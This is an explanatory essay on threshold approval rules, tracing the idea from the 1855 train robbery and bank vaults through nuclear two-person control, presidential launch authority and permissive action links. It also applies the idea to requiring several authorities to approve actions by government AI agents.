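# Threshold authorization: from the nuclear two-person rule to Byzantine quorums and government AI agents

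## What a threshold rule does and the two ways it fails

A threshold rule allows an action only when a set number of separate parties approve it. Banks use these rules for vaults and armed forces use them for nuclear weapons. Since 1979 cryptographers have known how to apply one to a secret key, so that no holder can recover the key alone.

A threshold rule may also be worth having for AI agents in government, which are software systems that take actions by themselves in pursuit of a task. An order from the top of a government has usually needed many officials to carry it out, and any of them could question it, delay it or refuse. If an agent with access to the right systems can carry out the order instead, those officials lose that chance. A concurrence rule, as the term is used here, would require several legal authorities, such as an executive official, a court and a legislature, to agree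 before the agent acts. It would be a threshold rule, so it could fail in the same ways as any other.

An approver is a person, office or machine whose approval counts. A "k of n" rule requires at least k of the n approvers to approve, and k is the threshold. An approver is captured when an attacker controls it through bribery, coercion, hacking or political pressure. An approver is silent when no attacker controls it but it cannot or will not respond in time.

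A forced act is one that goes ahead because an attacker has captured or deceived enough approvers. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, begins with an example. In November 1983, six robbers entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards each knew part of the vault combination. The robbers poured liquid accelerant over both guards and left with three tons of gold.

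A blocked act is a legitimate act that fails because too many approvers are captured or silent. In 2008 Terry Childs, the only person who held the access keys to San Francisco's city network, locked the city out of it for weeks and at first kept refusing access after his arrest. He counts as captured because an insider acting for himself is both the attacker and the approver. San Francisco was in effect running a 1-of-1 rule, so his refusal alone could block the city's access.

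*How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) explains why a system that protects information might require approval from several people instead of one trusted official. If a designer can identify one completely trustworthy person or device, the designer can generally extend trust from there to the rest of the system. Usually, though, the designer can assume at most that some of the parts are sound, without knowing which. Simmons saw redundancy as the only way to have more confidence in such a system than in its individual parts. For machines that break down at random, redundancy often means running a spare in parallel. People can fail deliberately and in secret, so for them it typically means requiring two or more knowledgeable people to concur. Simmons's model case was two-man control of nuclear weapons, and he described k-of-n schemes as a natural generalization of it.

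### Counting captures and silences

Under a k-of-n rule, an attacker who captures k approvers can force an act, whatever the others decide. An act is blocked if n − k + 1 approvers withhold approval, because only k − 1 remain to give it. Captured approvers may withhold on purpose and silent ones do so by default, but the effect is the same. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three captured approvers are enough to force an act, and any three who are captured or silent, in any combination, are enough to block one.

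The two numbers always add up to n + 1, whatever the threshold:

$$k + (n - k + 1) = n + 1$$

With a fixed set of approvers, raising the threshold by one means an attacker must capture one more approver to force an act, but it also takes one fewer absence to block an act. A designer who wants more protection against both failures has to add approvers.

Probabilities make the trade easier to see. Suppose each approver has a 10% chance of being captured, independently of the others. Under 2 of 2 the attacker needs both, and the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Under 2 of 3 the attacker succeeds with exactly two captures (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%) or with all three (0.1%), which makes 2.8%. For any k and n, with p as the chance of capture, the formula is

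$$P(\text{forced}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

The sum gives the probability that silence blocks a legitimate act if it starts at n − k + 1 and p is the chance of silence. The table uses 10% for capture and, in a separate calculation, 10% for silence. These round numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how often officials take bribes or miss calls.

| Rule | Act forced by capture | Legitimate act blocked by silence |
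|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |

Requiring all three of three approvers (3 of 3) instead of a single one cuts the chance of a forced act a hundredfold, but more than a quarter of legitimate acts then fail. With a spare approver who can act alone (1 of 2), legitimate acts nearly always go through, but an attacker has two people to try. Rules that require several approvers but not all of them do better. With these numbers, 3 of 5 beats 2 of 2 in both columns, though it requires finding three more approvers.

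The 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 rows have the same figure in both columns because in each case n = 2k − 1, so forcing and blocking take the same number of approvers. In *How to Share a Secret*, the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979) recommended this arrangement for protecting a cryptographic key divided into n pieces. The owner can recover the key after losing k − 1 pieces, but a thief who obtains k − 1 of the remaining k cannot. Shamir also applied the idea to a company whose executives sign checks digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to cooperate on each check is safe but inconvenient. If the company requires any three, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. For groups whose members distrust one another, Shamir generally advised avoiding individual vetoes, which can paralyze the group, and choosing k and n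 so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block it.

The silence column understates the chance of a block for every rule in the table, because captured approvers can block acts too. If each approver has a 10% chance of being captured and a further 10% chance of being silent, then one in five is unavailable to approve a legitimate act that the attacker opposes. The chance of a block rises to 36% for 2 of 2 and 48.8% for 3 of 3. For 2 of 3 it is 10.4%, and for 3 of 5 it is 5.8%. So even a balanced rule is easier to block than to force when either outcome would satisfy the attacker.

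This arithmetic assumes that approvers are captured independently of one another, and that they fall silent independently too. The results depend heavily on this assumption, which we test later when we discuss the choice of approvers. If a single cause captured all five approvers whenever it captured one, a 3-of-5 rule would be no safer than a single approver. Captures were linked in the Brink's-Mat robbery, where an insider told the robbers which two guards to threaten.

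### Always and never

Choosing a threshold means deciding how much blocking to accept in exchange for protection against forcing. For nuclear weapons, this trade-off is called the always/never dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) explain in *Pressing the Button* that the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never launch otherwise. A blocked act is therefore a failure of "always", and a forced act is a failure of "never". The match is inexact because "never" also covers accidents, such as a weapon going off in a fire, which bypass the approvers altogether. For deliberate use, the trade-off is the same as in the table, but the stakes are much higher in both columns.

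It is also harder than the table suggests, because an enemy can cause the silence. Deterrence depends on the enemy believing that retaliation will follow even a surprise attack, but that attack may kill the people whose approval the rule requires. Lewis and Tertrais point out that a state that cares most about "always" may accept a greater risk of unauthorized use. At the extreme, it might build a "dead hand", a system that ensures a launch even if the political leaders are dead.

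The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (nuclear command, control and communications) describes the dilemma as a balance between positive control, which keeps the weapons usable, and negative control, which prevents unwanted use. States also choose between assertive systems, in which leaders keep tight control, and delegative ones, in which lower-level commanders can act. Lewis and Tertrais note that states have moved back and forth between the two. Delegation allows commanders to act when no orders come from the top, but Giles David Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability between rivals when they give lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

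Lewis and Tertrais looked at all nine nuclear-armed states and found no evidence that adversaries regard those requiring a collective decision to launch as less credible. Such a requirement could weaken deterrence by making a launch less certain, so the finding offers modest reassurance to designers of threshold rules. However, nobody has run an experiment that would settle the question, and a state's credibility to its adversaries doesn't show whether the approvals would arrive in time.

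### Authority and ability

Lewis and Tertrais also distinguish authority, the legal right to order an act, from ability, the physical or technical power to carry it out. Discussions of "control" tend to conflate the two. In most nuclear-armed states, and perhaps all, the people with authority rank much higher than those with ability. Several of these states, including the United States, give legal authority to a single leader, who cannot personally launch a missile. Officers in the launch units hold the keys and the safe combinations.

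The codes in the system follow the same distinction between authority and ability. An authentication code proves that the person giving an instruction has the legal right to give it, while an enabling code unlocks the missile or warhead. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the two-person rule works on ability. It splits the power to take a step between people, which makes it more likely that the weapons will be used only on an order from the proper authority, but it does not stop that authority from giving a terrible order.

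A long chain of people may help a little with that. Lewis and Tertrais mention a submarine captain who indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order arrived in peacetime. But they do not put much weight on such resistance, because military discipline means that crews would obey in the vast majority of cases, and in a crisis they might obey even an irrational order.

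When an order needs hundreds of officials to carry it out, the ability to act is spread among them, however the law assigns authority. A government AI agent that can do their work would concentrate that ability in whoever can instruct it. A concurrence rule written only into law would divide authority but not ability, because the agent would still run for anyone with the right login. To divide ability as well, the agent's systems would have to block the action until the required approvals had arrived.

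### Two keys before nuclear weapons

Threshold rules are much older than their most familiar example, two officers turning launch keys, though Pedersen quotes a security researcher who dates the idea to the Cold War. Pedersen traces the sharing of power from the Roman Republic, which elected two chief magistrates so that each would restrain the other, to the separation of powers in the United States Constitution. Those arrangements divide authority, while the earliest case Pedersen found of dividing ability, with locks and keys around a physical asset, is from 1855.

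On the night of May 15 that year, thieves stole about £12,000 worth of gold bound for Paris from safes on a South-Eastern Railway train between London and Folkestone. They replaced it with lead shot. Each safe had two locks with different keys. Pedersen treats this as an early form of two-person control, with one key in London and the other in Folkestone so that nobody could open a safe on the train. But according to the British Transport Police account, staff in both towns held keys, and so did the captain of the Channel steamer, whose keys opened the safes at Boulogne. If the captain could open both locks alone, the railway did not have a two-person rule.

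*The Times* reported the trial of three of the thieves in January 1857, and Willmore (2025) transcribed the reports in *The Great Train Robbery*. The chief witness was a fourth thief, Edward Agar, who was already serving a life sentence. The prosecution itself warned the jury not to believe him without corroboration. By his account, the opportunity came when the railway replaced a lost key so that it could keep opening its safes. It sent the safes to the locksmiths, Chubb, for alteration. William Tester, the clerk who wrote the company's letters to Chubb, brought the new keys to a beer shop near London Bridge, where Agar pressed one in wax to copy it. For the other lock, an accomplice walked into the Folkestone office while the clerks were out, took the key from a cupboard and brought it to Agar at the door.

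The robbers needed only one of the two keys. Chubb testified that when he inspected the safes after the robbery, every one of the second locks was so corroded that its key would not work, apparently from long disuse. The company had been using only one lock on each safe. Nobody had reason to notice the corrosion, since a safe still opens and shuts when its second lock is not used. Pedersen blames the loss on administration rather than the equipment, which is fair if administration includes the failure to use the second lock.

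Banks took up the problem because they feared lawsuits. By the late nineteenth century American companies were renting out safe-deposit boxes, and customers who found a box empty could sue. In September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants often handled both keys, sometimes out of the customer's sight. It recommended that a company never keep a key to a rented box, that two people be present whenever the vault was opened or closed, and that a second person check the hour set on the time lock. Pedersen found no older document that sets out rules of this kind.

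By 1914 the practice was common enough for a company to rely on it in court. In an unsuccessful challenge to an Illinois inheritance-tax law, the National Safe Deposit Company argued that access to its boxes took a joint act, because they opened only with two keys or two combinations, one held by the renter and the other by the company. This is a 2-of-2 rule. The case concerned a renter who had died, a clear example of an approver who cannot respond.

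Pedersen suggests that other industries, including the makers of nuclear weapons, copied the banks, but found nothing from between 1914 and 1962 to document this theory. The earliest nuclear document in the review is a memorandum that President Kennedy issued on June 6, 1962. Pedersen searched open literature, so the armed forces may well have used two-person rules for years before then without leaving a public record.

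## What the second person checks in two-person control of nuclear weapons

The American military now publishes much of its two-person rule. One version is the U.S. Air Force's Instruction 91-101, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). "Surety" means keeping the weapons safe, secure and under control. The Air Force amended the instruction in April 2022, and the amended text appears to be current, since the Air Force supplement for Europe and Africa was still based on it in March 2024.

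The U.S. Air Force's 2013 instruction *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs*, which 91-101 replaced, aimed to ensure that a lone person "cannot" perform an incorrect act or an unauthorized procedure on a weapon. The stated aim is now only to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such acts. This better describes what a second person can do, since two people can still collude or miss the same mistake.

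### Who counts as a second person

The Air Force requires a commander to authorize each member of a two-person team. A supervisor must also verify that each member holds a reliability certification, has completed nuclear surety training, is assigned to the task, knows its surety requirements, and can "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure".

The last condition matters most because someone who watches a technician work on a warhead without knowing the procedure can report later that something happened, but is unlikely to stop a wrong step in time. Pedersen found no such condition in a 1979 report for the Navy. The report simply listed a two-man rule for access to nuclear material.

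A team member who detects a wrong step must act at once to stop it and must report it to a supervisor. Each person therefore has a veto over the other's departures from the authorized procedure. Pedersen paraphrases the condition as detecting "incorrect or unlawful" acts, but the Air Force's word is "unauthorized". The difference is important because a technician can compare a colleague's work with the written procedure, while whether an act is lawful may depend on facts that neither of them has.

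The rule applies inside "no-lone zones", areas that nobody may occupy alone. The Air Force marks them at entry points inside a site and forbids signs outside that would show where the weapons are. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they did not. Briefly losing sight of a colleague is acceptable if it creates no such opportunity. For example, one member of a team of three or more may use a lavatory in the zone if it gives no access to the weapon.

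Other provisions exclude two-person teams that would not provide a real second check. The guard controlling entry cannot count as the second person for someone inside. Two people with only interim reliability certifications cannot form a team. An unqualified visitor needs two qualified escorts who can recognize a wrong act.

Locks can replace the second person when the only aim is to keep a lone person out. For example, critical components can be stored behind two padlocks, with nobody able to open both. A lock could not replace the colleague who watches a repair, because that job requires understanding the work.

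The reliability certification comes from a screening program. Its purpose is to "select and maintain reliable individuals" for nuclear duties, according to an April 2024 manual quoted by Inside Defense. The criteria for the military's matching program for chemical weapons include emotional and mental stability, trustworthiness and physical competence, according to Pedersen. Screening is a weak safeguard by itself. Pedersen notes that Lufthansa's records rated the pilot Andreas Lubitz "100 percent fit" for duty. Lubitz later locked his colleague out of a Germanwings cockpit and crashed the plane.

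The Air Force also lets people depart from the two-person rule in an emergency, when there is an immediate threat to someone's safety or to a weapon's security, but they must report it. War exercises do not count as emergencies. The paragraph on emergencies does not require anyone to confirm one beforehand, so a lone person may have to make that judgment.

### From the president to the launch keys

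Launching a weapon shows most clearly what the two-person rule leaves out, although maintenance crews spend far more time under the rule than launch crews spend turning keys. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, reconstructs the launch sequence from public documents and interviews with former officials, but many details remain secret.

Long before a crisis, planners prepare a menu of strike options, and lawyers review them under the law of armed conflict. A military aide who stays near the president carries the menu in a briefcase known as the "football". The president can choose an option from the menu or ask for a new one, which lawyers also review, but more quickly.

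To give an order, the president contacts a command center, most likely the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, and reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". This code, often called the nuclear code, only confirms the president's identity and doesn't unlock anything.

The command center then converts the order into an encrypted message and broadcasts it to the launch crews, which could take as little as a minute. The message, reportedly about 150 characters long, contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the weapons. Each crew opens a safe, takes out a sealed card and compares the codes on it with those in the message.

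In a land-based missile crew, two officers then enter the plan number, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together at the set time. The keys in American silos are too far apart for one person to turn both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*). On a submarine, launch reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. Pedersen describes an older submarine procedure, from a 1987 Brookings Institution study, that kept verifying the order separate from launching the missiles. Two teams of officers verified the order, and neither included the captain, the navigator or the weapons officers. Crew members outside the launch sequence held the keys and handed them over only after the order was verified.

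| Step | What people check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planners prepare strike options | Lawyers review the options under the law of armed conflict | Whether an option will be lawful in a particular crisis |
| The president gives an order | The command center confirms the president's identity | Whether the order is lawful or wise |
| A crew receives the order | The officers confirm that the message is authentic | Whether the order is lawful or wise |
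| The crew launches | Each officer can see whether the other follows the procedure | Whether the order is lawful or wise |

Land-based missiles have a second threshold in addition to the two-key rule. A squadron of 50 missiles has five crews, and each crew casts one vote to launch by turning its keys. According to Knight-Boyle, two votes are enough to launch the missiles. The squadron therefore follows a 2-of-5 rule, in which each crew's vote requires 2-of-2 agreement between its members.

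This arrangement makes a legitimate order hard to block. At least one officer in each of four of the five crews would have to refuse, so six officers who made up three whole crews could refuse without stopping the launch. Suppose each officer has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others. A crew votes to launch only if both officers comply, so the chance of a vote from each crew is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The chance of getting at least two votes from five crews is then 94%. If each officer had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of a launch would still be 37%. These refusal rates are invented to illustrate how strongly the design favors "always" once an authentic order arrives.

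### What a launch officer cannot know

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile launch officer, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He was willing to launch, but he wanted to know what check at the top would ensure that the order was lawful. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know this. It removed him from missile training and later forced him out of the service.

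Hering had found a gap in two-person control. Knight-Boyle concludes that officers in underground launch centers would have effectively no context for an order. They wouldn't know why the president gave it or whether the United States was under attack, so they would have no basis for judging whether it was lawful. Comparing codes cannot help, because an unlawful order from the president would carry the same valid codes as a lawful one.

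Some former commanders think this division of labor is right. In a 2017 hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), retired general Robert Kehler testified that the military does not blindly follow orders and must refuse illegal ones. He had led U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations. But he placed the duty to raise legal concerns on senior leaders, including the head of Strategic Command. In his view, crews must have complete confidence that others have enforced the legal standards before the order reaches them.

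The legal standards are also difficult to apply. A strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear policy official, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans, but someone would have to demonstrate that it would. Nobody could do that from a 150-character message, because it would take intelligence about the enemy's forces and an estimate of what would happen without the strike.

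Officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command are better placed to judge an order because they see the warning data and can speak to the president. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if a president demanded a strike without any crisis, the right response would be to ask for more information and bring in other advisers. He thought it theoretically possible but implausible that these officers would simply comply with an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects that legal doubts would lead more often to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal.

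That safeguard is probably strongest against a president who orders a strike for no reason on an ordinary day. It is weaker in a war, when the legal arguments for a strike are easier to make. Weaver was not very worried about the first case but thought there was little protection against a president who became erratic during a war. A surprise attack might also leave no time for questions, since analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

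### One person decides

The president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The system requires two people at many points below the president, but the decision to launch follows a 1-of-1 rule.

This authority began as a restraint. The directive to the Air Force commander that led to the bombing of Hiroshima cited the approval of the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff. President Truman did not personally issue it. On August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the head of the bomb project reported that another bomb would soon be ready. The chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people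 was too horrible.

Marshall's note made the president's approval necessary. Truman later resisted giving the military custody of atomic weapons, saying he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. In September 1948 the National Security Council adopted a policy that the president would decide on the use of atomic weapons in war, which made his approval sufficient as well as necessary. Knight-Boyle argues that the justification for sole authority has since reversed. Truman wanted to prevent unnecessary use, whereas its defenders now mostly argue that one person can order retaliation quickly. Later presidents sometimes gave commanders advance permission to use the weapons.

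Senior officials have twice tried to add themselves as a further check. In 1974, when President Nixon was behaving erratically, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told military officials to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if President Trump ordered a launch.

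Neither instruction created a binding approval requirement. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates had no obligation to follow them, and that Schlesinger or Milley might have been able to do little even after learning of an order. In a memorandum to Congress in September 2021, Milley wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the "chain of command". He would help authenticate the order and make sure that the president was fully informed, which gave him a chance to advise but no power to refuse.

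An officer who held up a lawful order because Schlesinger or Milley had not approved it would also have taken a serious personal risk. Military law punishes disobedience of a lawful order with up to five years' confinement in peacetime and possibly death in wartime. It also requires officers to refuse unlawful orders, so an officer's legal safety depends on judging the order correctly, whether or not an informal approver has agreed to it.

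### How other countries divide the decision

Lewis and Tertrais found that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea, about which little is known, claims to require two people at certain points. The second person's job varies. In some arrangements, the two people make simultaneous movements or enter separate parts of a code. In others, an official stands beside the person giving the order to verify it, and may report to superiors through a separate chain. A state can also send separate orders down two chains of command, one for the missiles and one for the warheads. Separate chains offer more independence than two officers under the same commander, although both chains may still pass on the same bad order from the top.

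Countries differ more in who makes the decision. Lewis and Tertrais group Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel as parliamentary systems that tend to emphasize collective decisions, even where the prime minister has the legal authority to act alone. France and Russia look more like the United States. China may have made decisions more collectively in the past, but may no longer do so under Xi Jinping. NATO requires consensus among its members for a collective nuclear decision, but its three nuclear powers can use their own weapons independently.

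Expecting leaders to consult their colleagues is a weaker safeguard than a threshold rule. If a prime minister can legally give the order alone, and the launch system accepts it, colleagues can argue against a launch but cannot block it. Lewis and Tertrais want Congress to try to compel the president to consult the vice president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs when time allows, without giving any of them a veto. That could give the president better information, but the threshold would still be one.

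The most famous story of officers who had to agree comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him. Many retellings add that three officers had to consent and that only Arkhipov refused.

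Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave such an order, and it is unclear whether any formal rule gave Arkhipov a vote, so B-59 is poor evidence that a three-person rule prevented a nuclear war. If Orlov's account is broadly right, however, Arkhipov could question the reason for firing as well as the procedure. Unlike an American missile crew, he was at the scene and could consider whether the explosions were an attack or a signal to surface.

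### Giving each check to someone who can make it

Requiring more launch crews to agree would make it harder for rogue officers to launch without an order, but it would not answer Hering's question or protect against a reckless order from the president. If a hundred crews compare the same authentic message with the same codes, they should all reach the same conclusion.

A designer should therefore decide what each approver has to verify and provide the evidence to do so. The launch system does this well for identity and authenticity, which can be checked quickly by comparing codes. To check whether an attack is real, officers compare data from two kinds of sensor: satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track missiles in flight. This check can come too late, because the radars may need about ten minutes to detect a missile and the president may decide before then.

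Nobody has a comparable test for lawfulness at the moment of decision. Lawyers can review a plan in advance and advise in a crisis, but as Knight-Boyle notes, the order only has to satisfy officers in the chain of command, who are not lawyers. The president alone judges whether the strike is wise.

If every launch officer had to judge whether an order was legal, each crew would need the intelligence behind the strike. Sending it would take time and expose secrets, and crews might disagree. An enemy might also doubt that they would retaliate. Senator Ed Markey raised a democratic objection in 2017, arguing that the country should not rely on generals to check an elected president. A more workable arrangement would give the legal question to a few people close to the decision, with access to the facts and a clear right to withhold approval. Proposals to require a second signature for the first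 use of nuclear weapons take this approach, since a president who is not under attack usually has more time.

A concurrence rule for a government AI agent must also specify what each approval means. A court that receives only a notice that an executive official has signed a request can check the signature, much as a launch crew checks a code. To decide whether the agent's action is lawful, the court needs to see the proposed action and the facts behind it, and it needs the power to refuse.

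## Building authorization into the weapon with permissive action links

A law against using a weapon without approval cannot physically stop someone who already has the weapon. The United States faced this problem in Europe around 1960. American law required nuclear weapons to stay in American custody until fighting began, yet many of them were on allied bases, some already loaded on allied aircraft.

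Late in 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured nuclear weapon sites in Europe. The physicist Harold Agnew went with them. He was then science adviser to NATO's top commander, according to The National Interest's *When to Shoot a Nuclear Bomb With Your Gun*. Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* recounts what Agnew later told a conference about the visit. An allied aircraft stood ready for takeoff with working nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

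The details of the story are uncertain, but records from the time support its main point. The committee complained that American custody had become "fictional", according to a State Department appraisal from early 1961 in the National Security Archive. At a closed meeting of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said the United States had kept only token custody. He worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable allied country. The pilot had most of the ability to use the weapons, even though the decision was the president's.

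### Kennedy's order

Agnew suggested putting an electronic lock on the weapons, with Americans holding the master control. An ally could then possess a weapon without being able to use it. John Pender, a State Department official, reviewed a similar proposal in July 1961 and wrote that a lock could not prevent an ally from seizing a weapon, but would "probably remove the primary motive for seizure". Pender had also read a paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, which found no need for change. According to the summary reprinted by OpEd News, the paper's tone left him feeling that field units would use their weapons as they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

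President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, ordering locks for the weapons in NATO. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes the order and the memorandum it was based on, by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

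Wiesner offered five options. The narrowest covered the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. That option included weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters. Wiesner estimated that installation would take until August 1964, and the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million.

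The memorandum listed four possible purposes for a lock:

- to stop a mentally disturbed individual
- to meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle
- to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it

Wiesner expected the available locks to protect well against a disturbed individual and to deter troops from acting without permission. He thought the locks would need further development to fully protect a seized weapon.

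Many senior officers took the order as an insult. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the history of these locks, argues in *When your security is too secure* (2025) that they misread it, and that the government was worried about host countries and about enemy troops overrunning the bases, not about its own officers. Those were probably the main worries, but Wiesner's list included "our own" forces, and Kennedy turned down the options that would have exempted American-held weapons.

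The officers also had a practical objection. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that American troops might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed a headquarters or communications failed. This was a reasonable fear, and Holifield replied that one base the committee visited had relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. The committee had pressed for locks on weapons in allied hands, but it opposed them on American ships, where it thought they would risk delay and bring no benefit.

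The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records that the government gave the program the highest national priority in March 1963. According to Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the generals came to accept the locks because they could then move weapons closer to the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Installation still took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. In 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey had no lock, and the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over them.

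### What the lock does

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks a step in arming the weapon, so the other controls have no effect until someone enters the right code. The first models were electromechanical switches that accepted a preset number. Wiesner proposed a simpler device for bombs that could not quickly be fitted with such a switch, a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Many of these simpler locks stayed in use for decades, and Bellovin found that they still made up half of all PALs in 1981.

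Some PALs used a split-knowledge code, in which each of two people knew only half of the digits. The device itself enforced this 2-of-2 rule by staying locked until both had entered their digits. A two-person rule that relies on technicians watching each other works only if one of them notices a wrong step and intervenes.

Splitting a code this way gives each person a head start on guessing it. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, but someone who knows two of the digits has only 100 left to try. Mathematical key splitting avoids this weakness because a single share reveals nothing about the secret. Limiting wrong attempts also helps, and recent PALs permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. That protects against a forced act but adds another way to cause a blocked one, since a thief or a confused crew could disable the weapon.

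Later PALs also made the codes easier to manage. They use six- or twelve-digit codes, with different codes for different purposes. One code might arm a particular group of weapons, so that headquarters can release some without releasing all of them. Others disarm a weapon, test the lock or change the code. Changing the code prevents people who know only the old one from unlocking the weapon.

### Codes for the president, the missile and the warhead

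The code on the president's card is only one of at least three kinds that people lump together as "the nuclear codes".

| Code | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication code | Shows that an order comes from the president | Unlock a missile or a warhead |
| Missile enable code | Makes a missile ready to accept a launch command | Prove who gave the order |
| PAL code | Unlocks the warhead so that it can be armed | Prove who gave the order |

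According to Bellovin, air bases store PAL codes in encrypted form, and neither the card nor the president's briefcase contains them. The codes for land-based missiles are separate. The Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* calls them "launch/enable codes" and describes them as changing every year.

Bellovin explains that PALs in Europe protected weapons from host countries and enemy troops, while the coded switches on missiles in the United States protected them from their own launch crews. Even experts confuse the two names, and the best-known story about PALs is really about missile enable codes.

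### The Minuteman zeros

Bruce Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, including as a Minuteman missile launch officer, according to the National Park Service. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he wrote that the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, had set the Minuteman locks to eight zeros. The launch checklist required crews to make sure nobody had dialed in any other digit. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally seen to the installation of working locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

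When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the story, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). The Air Force added that launching a missile takes separate steps to enable it and to fire it, with codes that the launch centers do not store, as Commonplace Facts (2020) reports.

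Blair (2015) answered by quoting Air Force documents. According to a launch manual in force in June 1973, the code switches would normally be set to 00000000. Its launch checklist included a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. By March 1978, a new checklist required the crew to insert an unlock code first.

The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 explains the change. The command wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty, which would leave only one person awake at the controls. To make that safe, it planned on "removing the launch enable code" from the launch center and sending it to the crew only as part of a launch order.

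This evidence strongly supports Blair's main point. Until 1977 the launch centers held everything needed to enable the missiles, so crews did not have to wait for anyone outside to unlock them. The Air Force's description of codes stored elsewhere fits the system after 1977, and Blair faulted the reply for not mentioning the change.

Whether the code itself was eight zeros is less certain. The 1973 manual also said that turning the enable switch made a "secure code" available for transmission to the missile. The zeros may have been only the dial settings, with a different code stored in the equipment. The Air Force's denial could then be literally true, but the crew would have had the same power either way.

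The starting date is also unclear. Press reports dated the zeros from 1962, but the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on locks for these missiles.

Blair's explanation of the motive is plausible but has less documentary support. He wrote that the command worried less about unauthorized launches than about locks interfering with wartime orders. Lemnitzer had expressed much the same fear about the weapons in Europe, but the documents Blair quoted don't explain why the command had gone without real codes, only why it introduced them. The official history points to the new sleeping arrangements as the reason for the change, and Blair himself traced those arrangements to a plan to save money by using fewer crews. His complaints to Congress, which Bellovin credits, may also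 have contributed.

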